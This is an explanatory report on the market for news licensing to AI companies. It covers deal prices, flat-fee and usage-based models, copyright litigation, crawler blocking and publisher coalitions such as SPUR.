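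We can't tell from these two deals whether the price of news has risen. Meta may pay as much per year as OpenAI does, even though it gets only American and British content and OpenAI also gets News Corp's Australian papers. But Meta may also pay less than its maximum, and OpenAI pays partly in credits.

News Corp owns The Wall Street Journal and benefits when a high figure becomes public, because it can cite that figure in its next negotiation. The Journal's reporters may still well have had good sources for both stories.

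### What the companies have confirmed

The companies usually confirm that a deal exists but refuse to discuss the money. Spokespeople for Meta and News Corp did this in March, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*. OpenAI and Axel Springer also declined to give financial terms, America's Newspapers reported. The Columbia Journalism Review describes Amazon's deal with The New York Times as "reportedly" worth $20–25 million.

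Dotdash Meredith came closest to confirming its terms. OpenAI was paying the company at least $16 million a year, according to an Adweek report cited in Media & the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*. The finance chief of its parent company, IAC, had said on an earnings call that the deal also had "variable components", so the publisher could earn more than the minimum, although the remark doesn't show what the variable part depends on.

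The company, now called People Inc., has since reported "licensing and other" revenue of $52.7 million for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, according to Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Meta must therefore have paid less than $52.7 million that quarter, but how much less is unclear because Apple News and other licensing account for an unknown part of the total.

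### Deals without a public price

Meta signed multiyear agreements with seven publishers in December 2025: CNN, Fox, Le Monde, People Inc., USA TODAY Co., The Daily Caller and the Washington Examiner. None of the prices is public, but People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, Jon Roberts, has described his company's contract as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", meaning that Meta pays a flat fee for unlimited use. The other six agreements may have different terms.

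It's also unclear what rights Meta bought. Davies writes that Meta wanted to incorporate the publishers' content into Llama, its language model, which sounds like training. Everything-PR describes real-time news in Meta's assistant with links to the publishers' sites, which is retrieval. The contracts may cover both, as News Corp's does.

Condé Nast has since signed a multiyear deal with Meta too. Davies reported this on 30 November, the day Apple announced its own agreement with Condé Nast. Her two unnamed sources said that Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive, had disclosed the Meta deal at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. Because the meeting was so large, her report that the deal exists is probably reliable, but she doesn't give a price. David Buttle, a consultant she interviewed, thinks product and lifestyle journalism could be especially useful to Meta, whose new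 assistant, Muse, helps people shop. If so, Condé Nast's price may be a poor guide to the value of political reporting or local news.

The Associated Press's deal with Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, has no public price either. Adweek reported the deal on 4 November, citing two people familiar with the matter. It would be Anthropic's first paid licence with a digital news publisher.

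Summaries of Adweek's report differ on what AP supplies. Ehsan's *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (2026) describes it as "polling data" for election night and notes that the report doesn't mention election results, declarations of winners, or AP's archive. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), describes real-time election results, which Claude could display with a credit to AP.

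Results are more likely, because AP sells vote counts to broadcasters and OpenAI, and people often use "polling data" loosely for votes as they come in. AP also surveys voters, though, so Ehsan's wording could be literally correct. Neither summary describes anything beyond election data, so the deal isn't evidence that Anthropic has started paying for ordinary news. The companies haven't disclosed the deal's length, and Anthropic could have bought as little as one night of data.

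### Microsoft's marketplace

In each of these deals, one AI company negotiates directly with one publisher. Microsoft is trying to replace some of that negotiation with a marketplace where many publishers can sell to many AI companies.

Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) announced the Publisher Content Marketplace on 3 February, after a pilot of several months. Publishers offer their articles and state how buyers may use them. AI companies find and license the content they need for grounding, and the publishers receive payment and a report on use. Microsoft's Copilot was the first buyer, and Microsoft was adding Yahoo as another in February. The publishers that helped design the system included the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, People Inc., USA TODAY Co., Business Insider and Vox Media.

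Microsoft announced that publishers would set the licensing terms and be paid for "delivered value", but didn't explain how that value is measured. In Digiday's interview *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar was asked whether publishers earned money per question, per unit of text or in some other way. He replied that Microsoft was still working through the possibilities. It had negotiated with each publisher separately during the pilot, and hoped to move to a standard contract that a publisher could accept with a click.

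Kolar said a source should earn more if nobody can replace it and it helps someone make an expensive decision. A football score is available from many places, so no single source for it is worth much. This principle resembles the "indispensable" rule in the study by Mobius and his mostly Microsoft colleagues, and it would probably favour an exclusive investigation over a report on a press conference. Kolar also acknowledged that buyers need to know roughly what they will pay, which is difficult if every article has a different value.

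Content delivered through Microsoft's marketplace may not have a usage-based price. Publishers can bring a licence they negotiated elsewhere and use Microsoft only for delivery, so a flat-fee contract could run through the same system.

Microsoft's marketplace still appears to be operating. In September, Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*, described it as a current option for publishers. Everything-PR also lists a July deal in which Nine, an Australian media group, supplies real-time content to Copilot, though Nine may have signed directly with Microsoft rather than through the marketplace. No payout has become public. When AP joined in late 2025, its chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, called the marketplace "very early days and experimental", according to Digiday's *Associated Press deal cements Microsoft’s quiet rise in AI licensing*.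 She said AP wanted to be involved partly so that it could object when necessary.

### Amazon, Perplexity and other payment by use

Amazon has one known usage-based news deal. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Reach, the British publisher of the Mirror and the Express, agreed this year to let Amazon use its content for the Alexa assistant and the Nova AI model. The rate and Amazon's definition of a use are unknown. If Amazon trains Nova on Reach's articles, it can't count uses in the ordinary way, so the payments may depend only on answers that draw on the articles. Everything-PR dates the deal to March and still listed it in late November.

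Amazon doesn't seem to have settled on one way of paying publishers. It reportedly pays The New York Times a yearly sum within a narrow range, which looks more like a flat fee. Condé Nast and Hearst signed multiyear agreements in July 2025 to let Amazon use their content in Rufus, according to Digiday, but how Amazon pays them is unknown.

Perplexity's payment pool is closer to what Apple reportedly has. In August 2025 the company announced a $42.5 million pool for publishers, connected to a $5-a-month subscription called Comet Plus, and promised them 80% of the subscription revenue. Payment was to depend on visits people made through Perplexity's Comet browser, citations in its search answers, and tasks in which its AI agent used a publisher's page. Perplexity set the subscription price and the size of the initial pool, and it also counts the visits, citations and tasks.

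Under that formula, publishers would get $4 a month from each full-price subscriber. About 885,000 people would have to subscribe for a whole year to bring in $42.5 million, and publishers would earn more if subscriptions exceeded that.

Perplexity hasn't disclosed what individual publishers earn, and it is unclear whether the pool still operates on its original terms. Everything-PR named Perplexity as a buyer in its November 2026 update, but all three Perplexity deals it lists date from 2025. In one of them, USA TODAY Co. joined an advertising revenue-sharing arrangement. A publisher considering the pool would need to ask whether Perplexity is still making payments.

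ProRata promises publishers half of the revenue from its AI search engine, and more than 500 publications have joined. Rob Kelly, a former content-licensing executive who tracks these deals, said in September that as far as he knew, its publishers hadn't received any money yet. Half is a generous share, but a new search engine may have little revenue to divide.

Some publishers can instead charge an AI company every time its crawler copies a page. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes how this works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. The publisher sets a price of at least a tenth of a cent, and Cloudflare bills the AI company, keeps an undisclosed share and passes on the rest. Publishers can check the bill against their own server records, which they can't do with an AI company's count of its answers.

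A million copies at the minimum price would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare's share. A publisher would need to sell 50 billion copies a year to match the $50 million that News Corp reportedly gets from OpenAI. It could charge more, but an AI company that stores a page pays only once, no matter how many answers it uses the page in. Cloudflare's system was still in a closed test in November, and the company hasn't named any crawlers that pay.

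### What Rob Kelly's log of 99 deals shows

Most evidence for a shift in deals from training to retrieval comes from people who collect announcements. Kelly started a spreadsheet of deals in May 2024, and it had 99 entries by September 2026. He includes deals that companies announced or reporters uncovered, and takes details from press releases, financial filings and earnings calls.

Only about half of the deals involve news. In June, 48 of the log's 91 deals were for news and journalism, 16 for music or audio, and 12 for images or video, according to *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) from Kelly's own newsletter, Media & the Machine. A trend across the whole log could therefore differ from the trend in news.

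By Kelly's count, two of the 12 deals in 2023 gave an AI company live access to content or required it to credit its sources. There were 11 such deals in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and he expected 34 in 2026, out of 36 deals of all kinds.

Training has become less prominent in deals over the same period, though the decline may be smaller than it seems. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) summarizes Kelly's view that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now "the emphasis" in roughly 40 to 50% of deals. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a contract can include training without emphasizing it, as News Corp's deal with Meta may do. A proper comparison would require a count of the 2026 deals that include training at all. Kelly doesn't think training is finished, because people keep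 producing new material that AI companies could want.

The yearly figures also don't fit together well. Kelly counted 12 deals in 2023 and 28 in 2024, which leaves 51 for 2025 and the first half of 2026. He describes 2025 as a dip, so it should have had fewer than 28 deals. That would leave at least 24 for the first half of 2026, and a forecast of 36 for the full year would be too low. Perhaps he added older deals later, or couldn't date some of them. Errors of this size wouldn't cancel out the growth in live access, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers.

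OpenAI had made 18 of the 34 deals in the log by January 2025 (53%), and 24 of the 91 by June 2026 (26%). It was still the most frequent buyer, but it added only six deals in that time, while other companies together added 51.

A log like this misses any deal that both sides keep private. JC Cangilla, who used to make content deals for Meta, told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. At that rate, the 91 public deals in June would imply between 4,550 and 9,100 private ones. This is one person's guess, and it probably includes many small data purchases unrelated to news. But even if the true ratio were a tenth of his estimate, the log would be missing most deals.

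Counts also depend on what the collector accepts as a deal. Brown (2025), in *Platforms and Publishers*, listed 100 confirmed AI deals on 19 February 2025, three weeks after Kelly had counted 34. Brown's list included revenue-sharing agreements and covered about 704 news brands. Logue (2026), in *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker*, counted more than 90 disclosed deals in June 2026, with a focus on professional information. Comparing Brown's 2025 count with Kelly's 2026 count would wrongly suggest that the market had stopped growing.

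Counting deals also gives a small contract the same weight as a very large one. Kelly's early estimate of the money involved gave large contracts too much weight. He knew the prices of 16 of his first 34 deals. Those 16 averaged $24 million a year, and he applied that average to all 34 to get a market of $816 million a year. He warned that this might be too high, since the known prices came largely from big publishers. The estimate also treated minimum guarantees and possible totals as equivalent.

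### What happens when the first contracts end

OpenAI's earliest news contracts are now expiring, but very little is known about renewals. A renewal could be more informative than the original contract, because both sides would have some experience of how the AI company uses the articles.

The Associated Press signed a two-year deal with OpenAI in July 2023, which should have ended in mid-2025. Its next known contract with OpenAI, from May 2026, is narrower and covers vote counts in US elections. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strikes deal with the Associated Press* (2026) reports that it runs through the 2028 elections, while MediaPost says it ends in 2029. Both could be right if the contract continues briefly after the vote.

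The first AP contract let OpenAI train its models on the agency's stories, and the second gives ChatGPT current data. This change fits Kelly's account of a market moving from training to live access. But AP and OpenAI may have renewed the first deal privately, so we can't conclude that OpenAI lost interest in AP's archive.

Axel Springer's contract is a better test. OpenAI announced it on 13 December 2023, and it reportedly lasts three years, so it should expire this month. It covers both training and answers. If OpenAI already has what it needs from the older articles, a new contract would give some idea of what it will pay for current reporting alone. A price close to the old $13 million a year would suggest that current reporting accounted for most of the value. Fortune (2023) reported that the deal isn't exclusive, so Axel Springer can also look for better offers.

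The other large contracts expire later. Axios signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2025. News Corp's and Le Monde's five-year deals with OpenAI, signed in 2024, should last until 2029.

### Where Apple's reported terms fit

Apple's reported terms are towards the usage-based end of the range. People Inc. is a useful company for comparison because it has signed contracts at several points along it:

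| Buyer | How the buyer reportedly pays People Inc. |
|---|---|
| Meta | Flat fee for unlimited use |
| OpenAI, in the 2024 contract | Minimum guarantee of $16 million a year, plus a variable part |
| Apple, for Siri AI | Share of a pool, according to use |
| Microsoft | Payment per use through the marketplace |

If Apple offers no minimum payment, People Inc. takes on more risk from low use than it does with Meta or OpenAI. Microsoft's terms may be just as risky for a publisher, but a marketplace with many buyers could grow, unlike a fixed pool.

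Many of Apple's partners also sell to other AI companies, which reduces their risk if they earn little from Apple's pool in its first year. Ten of the 21 partners on the list that Voorhees and others reproduced also have reported deals with OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon or Microsoft: the Associated Press (AP), The Atlantic, Axios, CNN, Condé Nast, The Guardian, Hearst, People Inc., USA TODAY Co. and The Washington Post. AP has also sold to Snowflake and, reportedly, to Anthropic.

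News Corp may also belong in this group, although Apple didn't name it on 30 November. Everything-PR lists an agreement between the two companies that News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, announced in October 2025 and called "significant". Its terms are unknown. It could be one of the earlier Apple contracts that reportedly included training rights, but no report links it to them.

None of Apple's other 11 partners, which include the BBC, RNZ, The Telegraph, The Chosun Daily and three Canadian newspaper publishers, appear in Everything-PR's tables of deals. Some may have private contracts or be among the hundreds of unnamed publications in Google's News AI pilot. Apple may be the first AI company to pay the rest. If so, they had no earlier contract of their own to compare with Apple's offer.

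## Why do AI companies pay for news, and what sets the price?

An AI company has reason to buy a news licence when the licence costs less than going without one. It will pay at most the value licensed access adds to its product, plus the legal and practical cost of using the articles without permission. A publisher will accept no less than it loses by signing. The price falls between those limits and depends mainly on which side can more easily do without a deal.

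### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newspaper's articles are worth $5 million a year to an AI assistant, and the company behind it could take them from the open web without a licence. The company would face a 5% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that costs $40 million, an expected cost of $2 million. It would also spend $500,000 getting around the newspaper's blocks, and lose another $500,000 because its copies would arrive later and be less complete than a direct feed. A licence would save the company $3 million a year, so that is the most it would pay for one.

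The newspaper expects signing to cost it $1 million a year, mostly in readers who get the story from the assistant instead. Any price between $1 million and $3 million leaves both sides better off. But the upper limit can move a long way:

| Change | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|
| None | $3 million |
| Courts allow unlicensed use | $1 million, for better access |
| Courts forbid unlicensed use | $5 million, because the only alternative is to leave the articles out |
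| The newspaper's blocks become impossible to get around | $5 million, for the same reason |
| A rival with the same stories signs first | Close to nothing for future articles |

The lowest price the newspaper will accept covers only the losses that signing would cause. If the assistant will answer from a rival's report anyway, many readers will leave whether or not the newspaper signs, so that price falls towards zero. AI can therefore seriously harm a publisher without giving it a strong claim to a high price.

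A publisher that signs may also give up the right to sue, as in some of Google's British contracts, and it risks its reputation if the assistant gets a story wrong and names the publisher as the source.

### How often do assistants get the news wrong?

Errors in their assistants' answers give AI companies a reason to want better news. The largest study of these errors is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and whether they kept opinion separate from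 fact.

The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing problems were the most common. In 31% of the answers, the assistant gave no source, gave a wrong or unverifiable one, or made claims its source didn't support. One answer in five had a significant accuracy problem.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which raised the average. The other three assistants averaged about 34%. The graders worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, which may have made them strict.

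The BBC had run a smaller round a few months earlier, and the share of answers with a significant problem in its own results fell from 51% to 37% between the two. There doesn't seem to have been a later round, and the AI companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to how assistants perform now.

The differences between questions may be less dated. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants were most likely to go wrong on stories that were still changing, where current newsroom reporting should help most.

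### Would a licence reduce the errors?

A licence can prevent some errors. A direct feed gives the assistant the latest version of a story, including corrections. A contract can also require proper links and name someone who must fix mistakes quickly.

But a licence doesn't stop a model from misreading an article. In the BBC's first round, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to the German broadcaster DW. In the second round, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact and altered a quotation from it. It also linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information, the only one of these errors that a contract with Radio France might have prevented.

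Apple's notification summaries are an even clearer case, because better access to news couldn't have prevented their errors. The feature condensed alerts that news apps had already sent to the phone, sometimes combining several into one line. Although it worked from the publishers' own current words, it still produced false headlines under their names, including the one about the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive. Apple kept news summaries switched off for more than a year while it improved the feature, according to MacRumors.

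The EBU study didn't compare licensed sources with unlicensed ones. Gemini did worst, months after Google signed its deal with the Associated Press, but this is weak evidence that licensing doesn't improve accuracy because the assistants were asked to use the broadcasters' material rather than AP's. A proper test would put the same questions to one assistant with and without its licensed feed. Until someone publishes one, Apple's claim that its partnerships will make answers "more timely and accurate" is more convincing on timeliness than on accuracy.

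These errors also harm publishers. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained mistakes. A publisher that expects many errors should ask for more money or for control over how its name appears.

### Training and retrieval under US copyright law

US copyright law has no special rule for AI, so courts apply a general exception called fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Training and retrieval differ most on purpose and market effect.

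Training copies millions of articles in full, but the finished model rarely reproduces any particular one, so a judge may see the purpose as quite different from the newspaper's. With retrieval, the purpose is close to the newspaper's own, because the user gets the substance of a specific article and the answer may replace a visit to the newspaper's site. But copyright doesn't protect facts, so an AI company has a better defence if the answer only restates facts in new words.

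*The New York Times v. OpenAI* is the main American news case. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the case had not reached trial by mid-October 2026, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). The two companies want the judge to decide before any trial that training is fair use. The news organizations have asked the judge not to, arguing that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, as *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* (Law360) reports. The judge had not ruled by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

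OpenAI has considerable outside support for its position on training. On 30 October it published excerpts from 20 court filings in its favour, from library associations, law professors, technology groups and others. OpenAI chose the excerpts itself and included none from filings for the newspapers, so they don't show how opinion divides overall. The US government told the court that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*), but its view doesn't bind the judge.

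Even a small chance of losing in court could justify large payments. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and US law normally allows damages of at least $750 for each work infringed. If all of them qualified, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, and avoiding a 1% chance of losing that much would be worth $81 million. That is more than any AI company is known to pay a news publisher in a year. The amount at risk is probably much smaller, because courts have already narrowed some claims and some articles may not qualify for separate damages.

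The cases against Perplexity concern retrieval more directly, since its main product fetches web pages and answers questions from them. Tobitt counted around six by June 2026, brought by publishers including The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and CNN. None seems to have produced a ruling on whether retrieval is fair use.

### What settlements show about price

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to the largest AI copyright settlement, paying authors and book publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The judge had already found that training on the books was fair use, so the settlement covered Anthropic's past downloading and keeping of pirated copies from illegal online libraries. It is therefore not a price for training, though it is often quoted as one. The settlement didn't license future training, resolve claims over what Claude writes in its answers, or cover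 news articles.

A newspaper can't price its archive at $3,000 an article, because AI companies mostly copied news from publishers' own websites rather than from pirate libraries. But the settlement showed AI companies that they can end up paying a lot for how they obtained text, even if a court approves of how they used it.

The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo is a closer precedent for news. It sued OpenAI, then settled in June 2026 by signing a commercial agreement, shortly after announcing its separate deal with Google. A lawsuit can therefore be part of negotiating a licence rather than a refusal to sell. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, told the business channel CNBC in November that AI companies should "pay us for our journalism, or we'll sue you".

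Many publishers sue AI companies and license content to them at the same time. USA TODAY Co. sued OpenAI in early October 2026, less than two months before Apple named the publisher as a partner. By Tobitt's count, OpenAI has around 20 licensing deals with publishers and faces about as many active lawsuits.

David Buttle, who worked on the Financial Times's deal with OpenAI, thinks some AI companies pay publishers mainly to avoid lawsuits. He told the journalist Ulrike Langer that Le Monde's guaranteed payments from AI companies are "basically a risk mitigation deal from the other side". If he's right and the courts side with the AI companies, those payments could fall sharply when the contracts end. Buttle now helps run a publishers' coalition that wants payment to be based on use, so he has an interest in playing down flat fees. Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, whose paper already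 gets guaranteed payments, asked in June why he should pay to join such a group.

### The view that reading public pages needs no licence

AI companies also argue on principle that they shouldn't have to buy licences, because anyone may read a public web page and learn from it, nobody owns a fact, and search engines have copied the open web for decades. In the *Times* case, a trade group has argued, much as Google has, that training is a form of analysis. A publisher that doesn't want the public to read its articles can put up a paywall. A general duty to buy licences could also leave AI to the few companies that can afford them, which helps explain why some library and digital-rights groups support OpenAI.

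Publishers reply that an article being free to read doesn't make it free to copy and resell. A person who reads a newspaper doesn't copy a million articles and sell answers based on them. Doug Leeds, whose organization Really Simple Licensing (RSL) writes licensing terms for websites, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, that publishers let search engines use a little of their content because search sent readers back. An assistant that replaces the visit has broken that bargain.

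The two sides are partly arguing about different acts. The case for free use is strong for training and for bare facts, but much weaker when an assistant fetches a newly published article and gives its substance to someone who would otherwise have read it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took roughly this position when it asked on 29 October to file a brief supporting neither side. It considers OpenAI's training likely to be fair use, but not ChatGPT's fetching of web pages and reproducing them in answers.

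A ruling along those lines would make training rights cheaper and retrieval rights more expensive. Buttle expects a precedent against unlicensed retrieval would be "likely to force a licensing market into existence". Even if AI companies won on both points, they would still have some reason to pay, because fair use doesn't oblige a newspaper to open its paywall or supply a fast, clean feed.

### How publishers block crawlers

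A publisher usually refuses crawlers through robots.txt, a file at a fixed address on its website. The file names crawlers and lists the pages each should avoid. Well-behaved crawlers read the file first and follow it, but nothing forces them to.

Most publishers have listed the crawlers they want to keep out, so someone has to notice each new one. In May 2026, Dow Jones, the News Corp company that publishes The Wall Street Journal, switched to refusing every crawler it hasn't approved. Deck (2026) made the change public on 24 November in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. The Journal's approved list has more than 60 entries, including search engines and three crawlers from OpenAI, which already pays News Corp. A Dow Jones executive told Deck that the policy is a signal to everyone else that they must negotiate.

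*More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported that Reuters and Time had made similar changes by June. Refusing all crawlers by default is still rare. An analysis of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites found that about 2% do so, and many of those belong to News Corp.

Publishers can also block crawlers at the server, which refuses to send them the page. This enforces the block instead of relying on the crawler to cooperate (Pollitt, 2026, *Should I Block AI Crawlers At Robots.txt Or Server Level?*). People Inc. made this its default at the beginning of 2026 and went from blocking 2,000 bots to more than 30,000. Small newsrooms can do this too. Bay City News, a local outlet in the San Francisco area, found a way to shut out bots that had ignored its robots.txt file (Nakashima, 2026, *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*).

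Server blocks can fail as well, because a crawler can disguise itself as an ordinary reader's browser. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of doing this. In September around 300 publishers asked the US Congress to ban disguised crawlers, according to *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI companies can also buy pages from someone else. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) relays a complaint that a company can get articles far faster with free credits from scraping services such as Exa and Parallel than by negotiating a licence. Blocking a newspaper's site also doesn't remove copies of its stories from other sites.

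OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are backing a new way for websites to opt out of AI training (TechRadar's *‘We believe this is a practical step toward an open web’*). Opting out wouldn't by itself stop retrieval, which is what most recent news deals are for.

### Does blocking help a publisher bargain?

Blocking AI crawlers should raise the price by making unlicensed use harder, but it may also reduce the publisher's readership. Zhao and Berman (2025) tested the effect on readership in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, using data from before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. About three-quarters of the top publishers they studied had blocked AI crawlers, at different times from mid-2023. The researchers compared the change in visits to sites that had just blocked them with the change at sites that had not yet blocked them or never did.

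Visits to the blocking sites fell by about 7% relative to the others within six weeks. Some of those lost visits could have been from bots, so Zhao and Berman also looked at a panel of American households. They found a decline of about the same size, but the panel had too few people for them to be confident in it.

The result suggests, but doesn't prove, that blocking drives readers away. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI assistants stopped mentioning publishers that blocked their crawlers, which made people less likely to visit those publishers directly. That seems a lot to happen in six weeks, when AI was sending news sites very few readers. Publishers also chose when to block, and some may have blocked because they already expected their traffic to fall. But if even part of the effect is real, a threat to withhold articles is less credible, because carrying it out hurts the publisher too.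 Some publishers unblocked AI crawlers in 2024.

Keeping articles out of AI assistants may affect publishers differently now. Assistants send more readers than they did in 2023, so a publisher has more to lose by disappearing from their answers. But they also answer more questions completely, which may give publishers a stronger reason to keep their articles out. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

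### Charging crawlers instead of refusing them

Some publishers would rather charge for crawling. Cloudflare is testing a system that charges for each page copied, and Amazon's cloud business and a company called TollBit offer other ways to charge.

RSL instead lets a publisher add a file to its site with licensing terms that crawlers can read automatically. For example, the terms might allow search engines to index an article but require AI companies to pay to use it in answers. This is more flexible than a yes or no, but a crawler that ignores robots.txt can ignore this file too. RSL also has a collective with about 1,500 media members, including The Guardian, the Associated Press and USA TODAY Co. The collective plans to sell AI companies access to all its members' content for a single price, but the licence wasn't active when the Reuters Institute described it.

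There is little sign yet that charging AI crawlers brings publishers real money. Cosmin Ene, an advocate of payment by use, told Langer in the summer of 2026 that he expected nothing meaningful for another 12 to 24 months. Neither Cloudflare nor RSL has announced substantial payments to news publishers. People Inc.'s $52.7 million quarter came after it began strict blocking, but the contributors it named, Meta and Apple News, had negotiated contracts with it. The figure is therefore not evidence that charging crawlers works, though blocking may have helped in those negotiations.

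Charging by the page could still suit small publishers better than lump-sum licences do. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) points out that these licences work well between two large parties but become impractical with thousands of small ones, because each negotiation costs money. The licences also put the same price on a unique technical guide and a routine news item.

### Many outlets, one story

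A publisher's biggest weakness in these negotiations is that others usually have the same news. Mobius and colleagues examined answers about the war between Iran and the United States. Only about one in ten of the cited facts came from a single publisher, compared with almost half of the commentary. An AI company that lost one newspaper's reporting would have kept nearly all the facts but lost many of the opinions and explanations.

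This was an extreme case, since hundreds of outlets were covering the war. A local paper may be the only one to report on a school board meeting, though few people will ask an assistant about it. A publisher can get a high price only if its reporting is both in demand and hard to replace.

Suppose ten newspapers cover the same state government, and an assistant needs only one of them to answer questions worth $5 million a year. If all ten negotiated together, they could ask for up to $5 million, or $500,000 each. If they negotiate separately, none can ask for much, because the AI company can turn to another paper, and once one has signed, the other nine add almost nothing.

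AI companies seem to buy selectively. Madhav Chinnappa, who worked at Google for more than a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. The pattern isn't strict, since OpenAI has signed several American publishers and two Indian ones. Buttle expects news agencies to supply AI systems with most of their straightforward reporting of events, which would help explain why AP has so many AI customers.

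A publisher's legal claims are much harder to replace than its news. If OpenAI copied a newspaper's archive unlawfully, a licence from a rival newspaper would not settle that claim. A large publisher with a big archive and money for lawyers can therefore get a good price even when its news is widely available elsewhere. A small publisher may have an equally good claim per article but be unable to afford to sue.

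### Negotiating without a market price

Publishers also negotiate without knowing what their work is worth to the buyer, because only the AI company has full records of how it is used. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) argues that lump-sum deals, including News Corp's with OpenAI, are a poor way to find out what content is worth. It also argues that unsettled copyright law leaves sellers to choose between an expensive lawsuit and staying out of the market.

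For now, publishers can get some guidance from what readers pay for subscriptions or what other media pay an agency for its stories. *Market Design for AI* (2026) warns that this will get harder if AI becomes the main customer for written work, because there will be no separate price to compare with. Early contracts could therefore influence prices for a long time. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) makes a similar point about the first prices and the shares that intermediaries take, and calls for governments to act before those terms become normal.

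### What SPUR is trying to do

The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) is the news industry's main collective attempt to address these weaknesses. The BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and The Telegraph launched the member-funded coalition in February 2026. It grew from 37 members in June to more than 80 in over 20 countries by 12 October, when The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist joined (The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026)).

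In October, SPUR released a technical standard for how AI companies should report their use of articles. The standard separates five events: the system retrieves an article, uses it as a basis for an answer, cites it, or displays part of it, or the user engages with it, for example by tapping a link. SPUR doesn't negotiate prices, but a contract could attach a different payment to each event. In the earlier hurricane example, both sides would at least share definitions of what counts as a use.

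The standard doesn't solve the problem of trust, because the AI company would still report the figures that determine its own bill. Buttle proposes that contracts include audit rights. A bigger obstacle is that no leading AI developer had committed to using the standard by July, according to Langer, though Microsoft had attended a workshop about it. In October SPUR was still inviting large technology companies to join an advisory board.

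Publishers' earlier alliances, mostly in advertising, give little reason for confidence in SPUR. A former News UK executive concedes this in Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* but thinks SPUR could do better because it is about permission rather than price. Members still make their own deals, and at least five of Apple's named partners belong to SPUR: AP, the BBC, The Guardian, The Telegraph and The Atlantic.

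### The limits that competition law sets

The ten newspapers in the example would gain most by agreeing on a price and refusing to sell below it. In the United States that could be illegal, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors to fix prices, and a joint refusal to sell carries similar risks. SPUR avoids such agreements. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it is not a collective licensing organization, and members keep full control of their own deals.

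RSL's collective would go further by charging one price for everyone's work. American songwriters have sold music to radio stations this way for decades. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that such blanket licences aren't automatically illegal, partly because songwriters could still license their work individually. RSL's members could also make separate deals, which should help its legal case, but courts haven't tested its plan.

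A proposed US law, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA), would let news organizations bargain and withhold their content as a group. A speaker cited by the American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) compared it with similar policies in Australia and Canada, which, unlike the US bill, require the news organizations that benefit to register. The advocacy group Public Knowledge explains its opposition to the bill in *Is the JCPA Coming Back?*. The think tank ICLE argues more generally that competition law can't guarantee publishers payment, because most of these disputes are about copyright and licensing.

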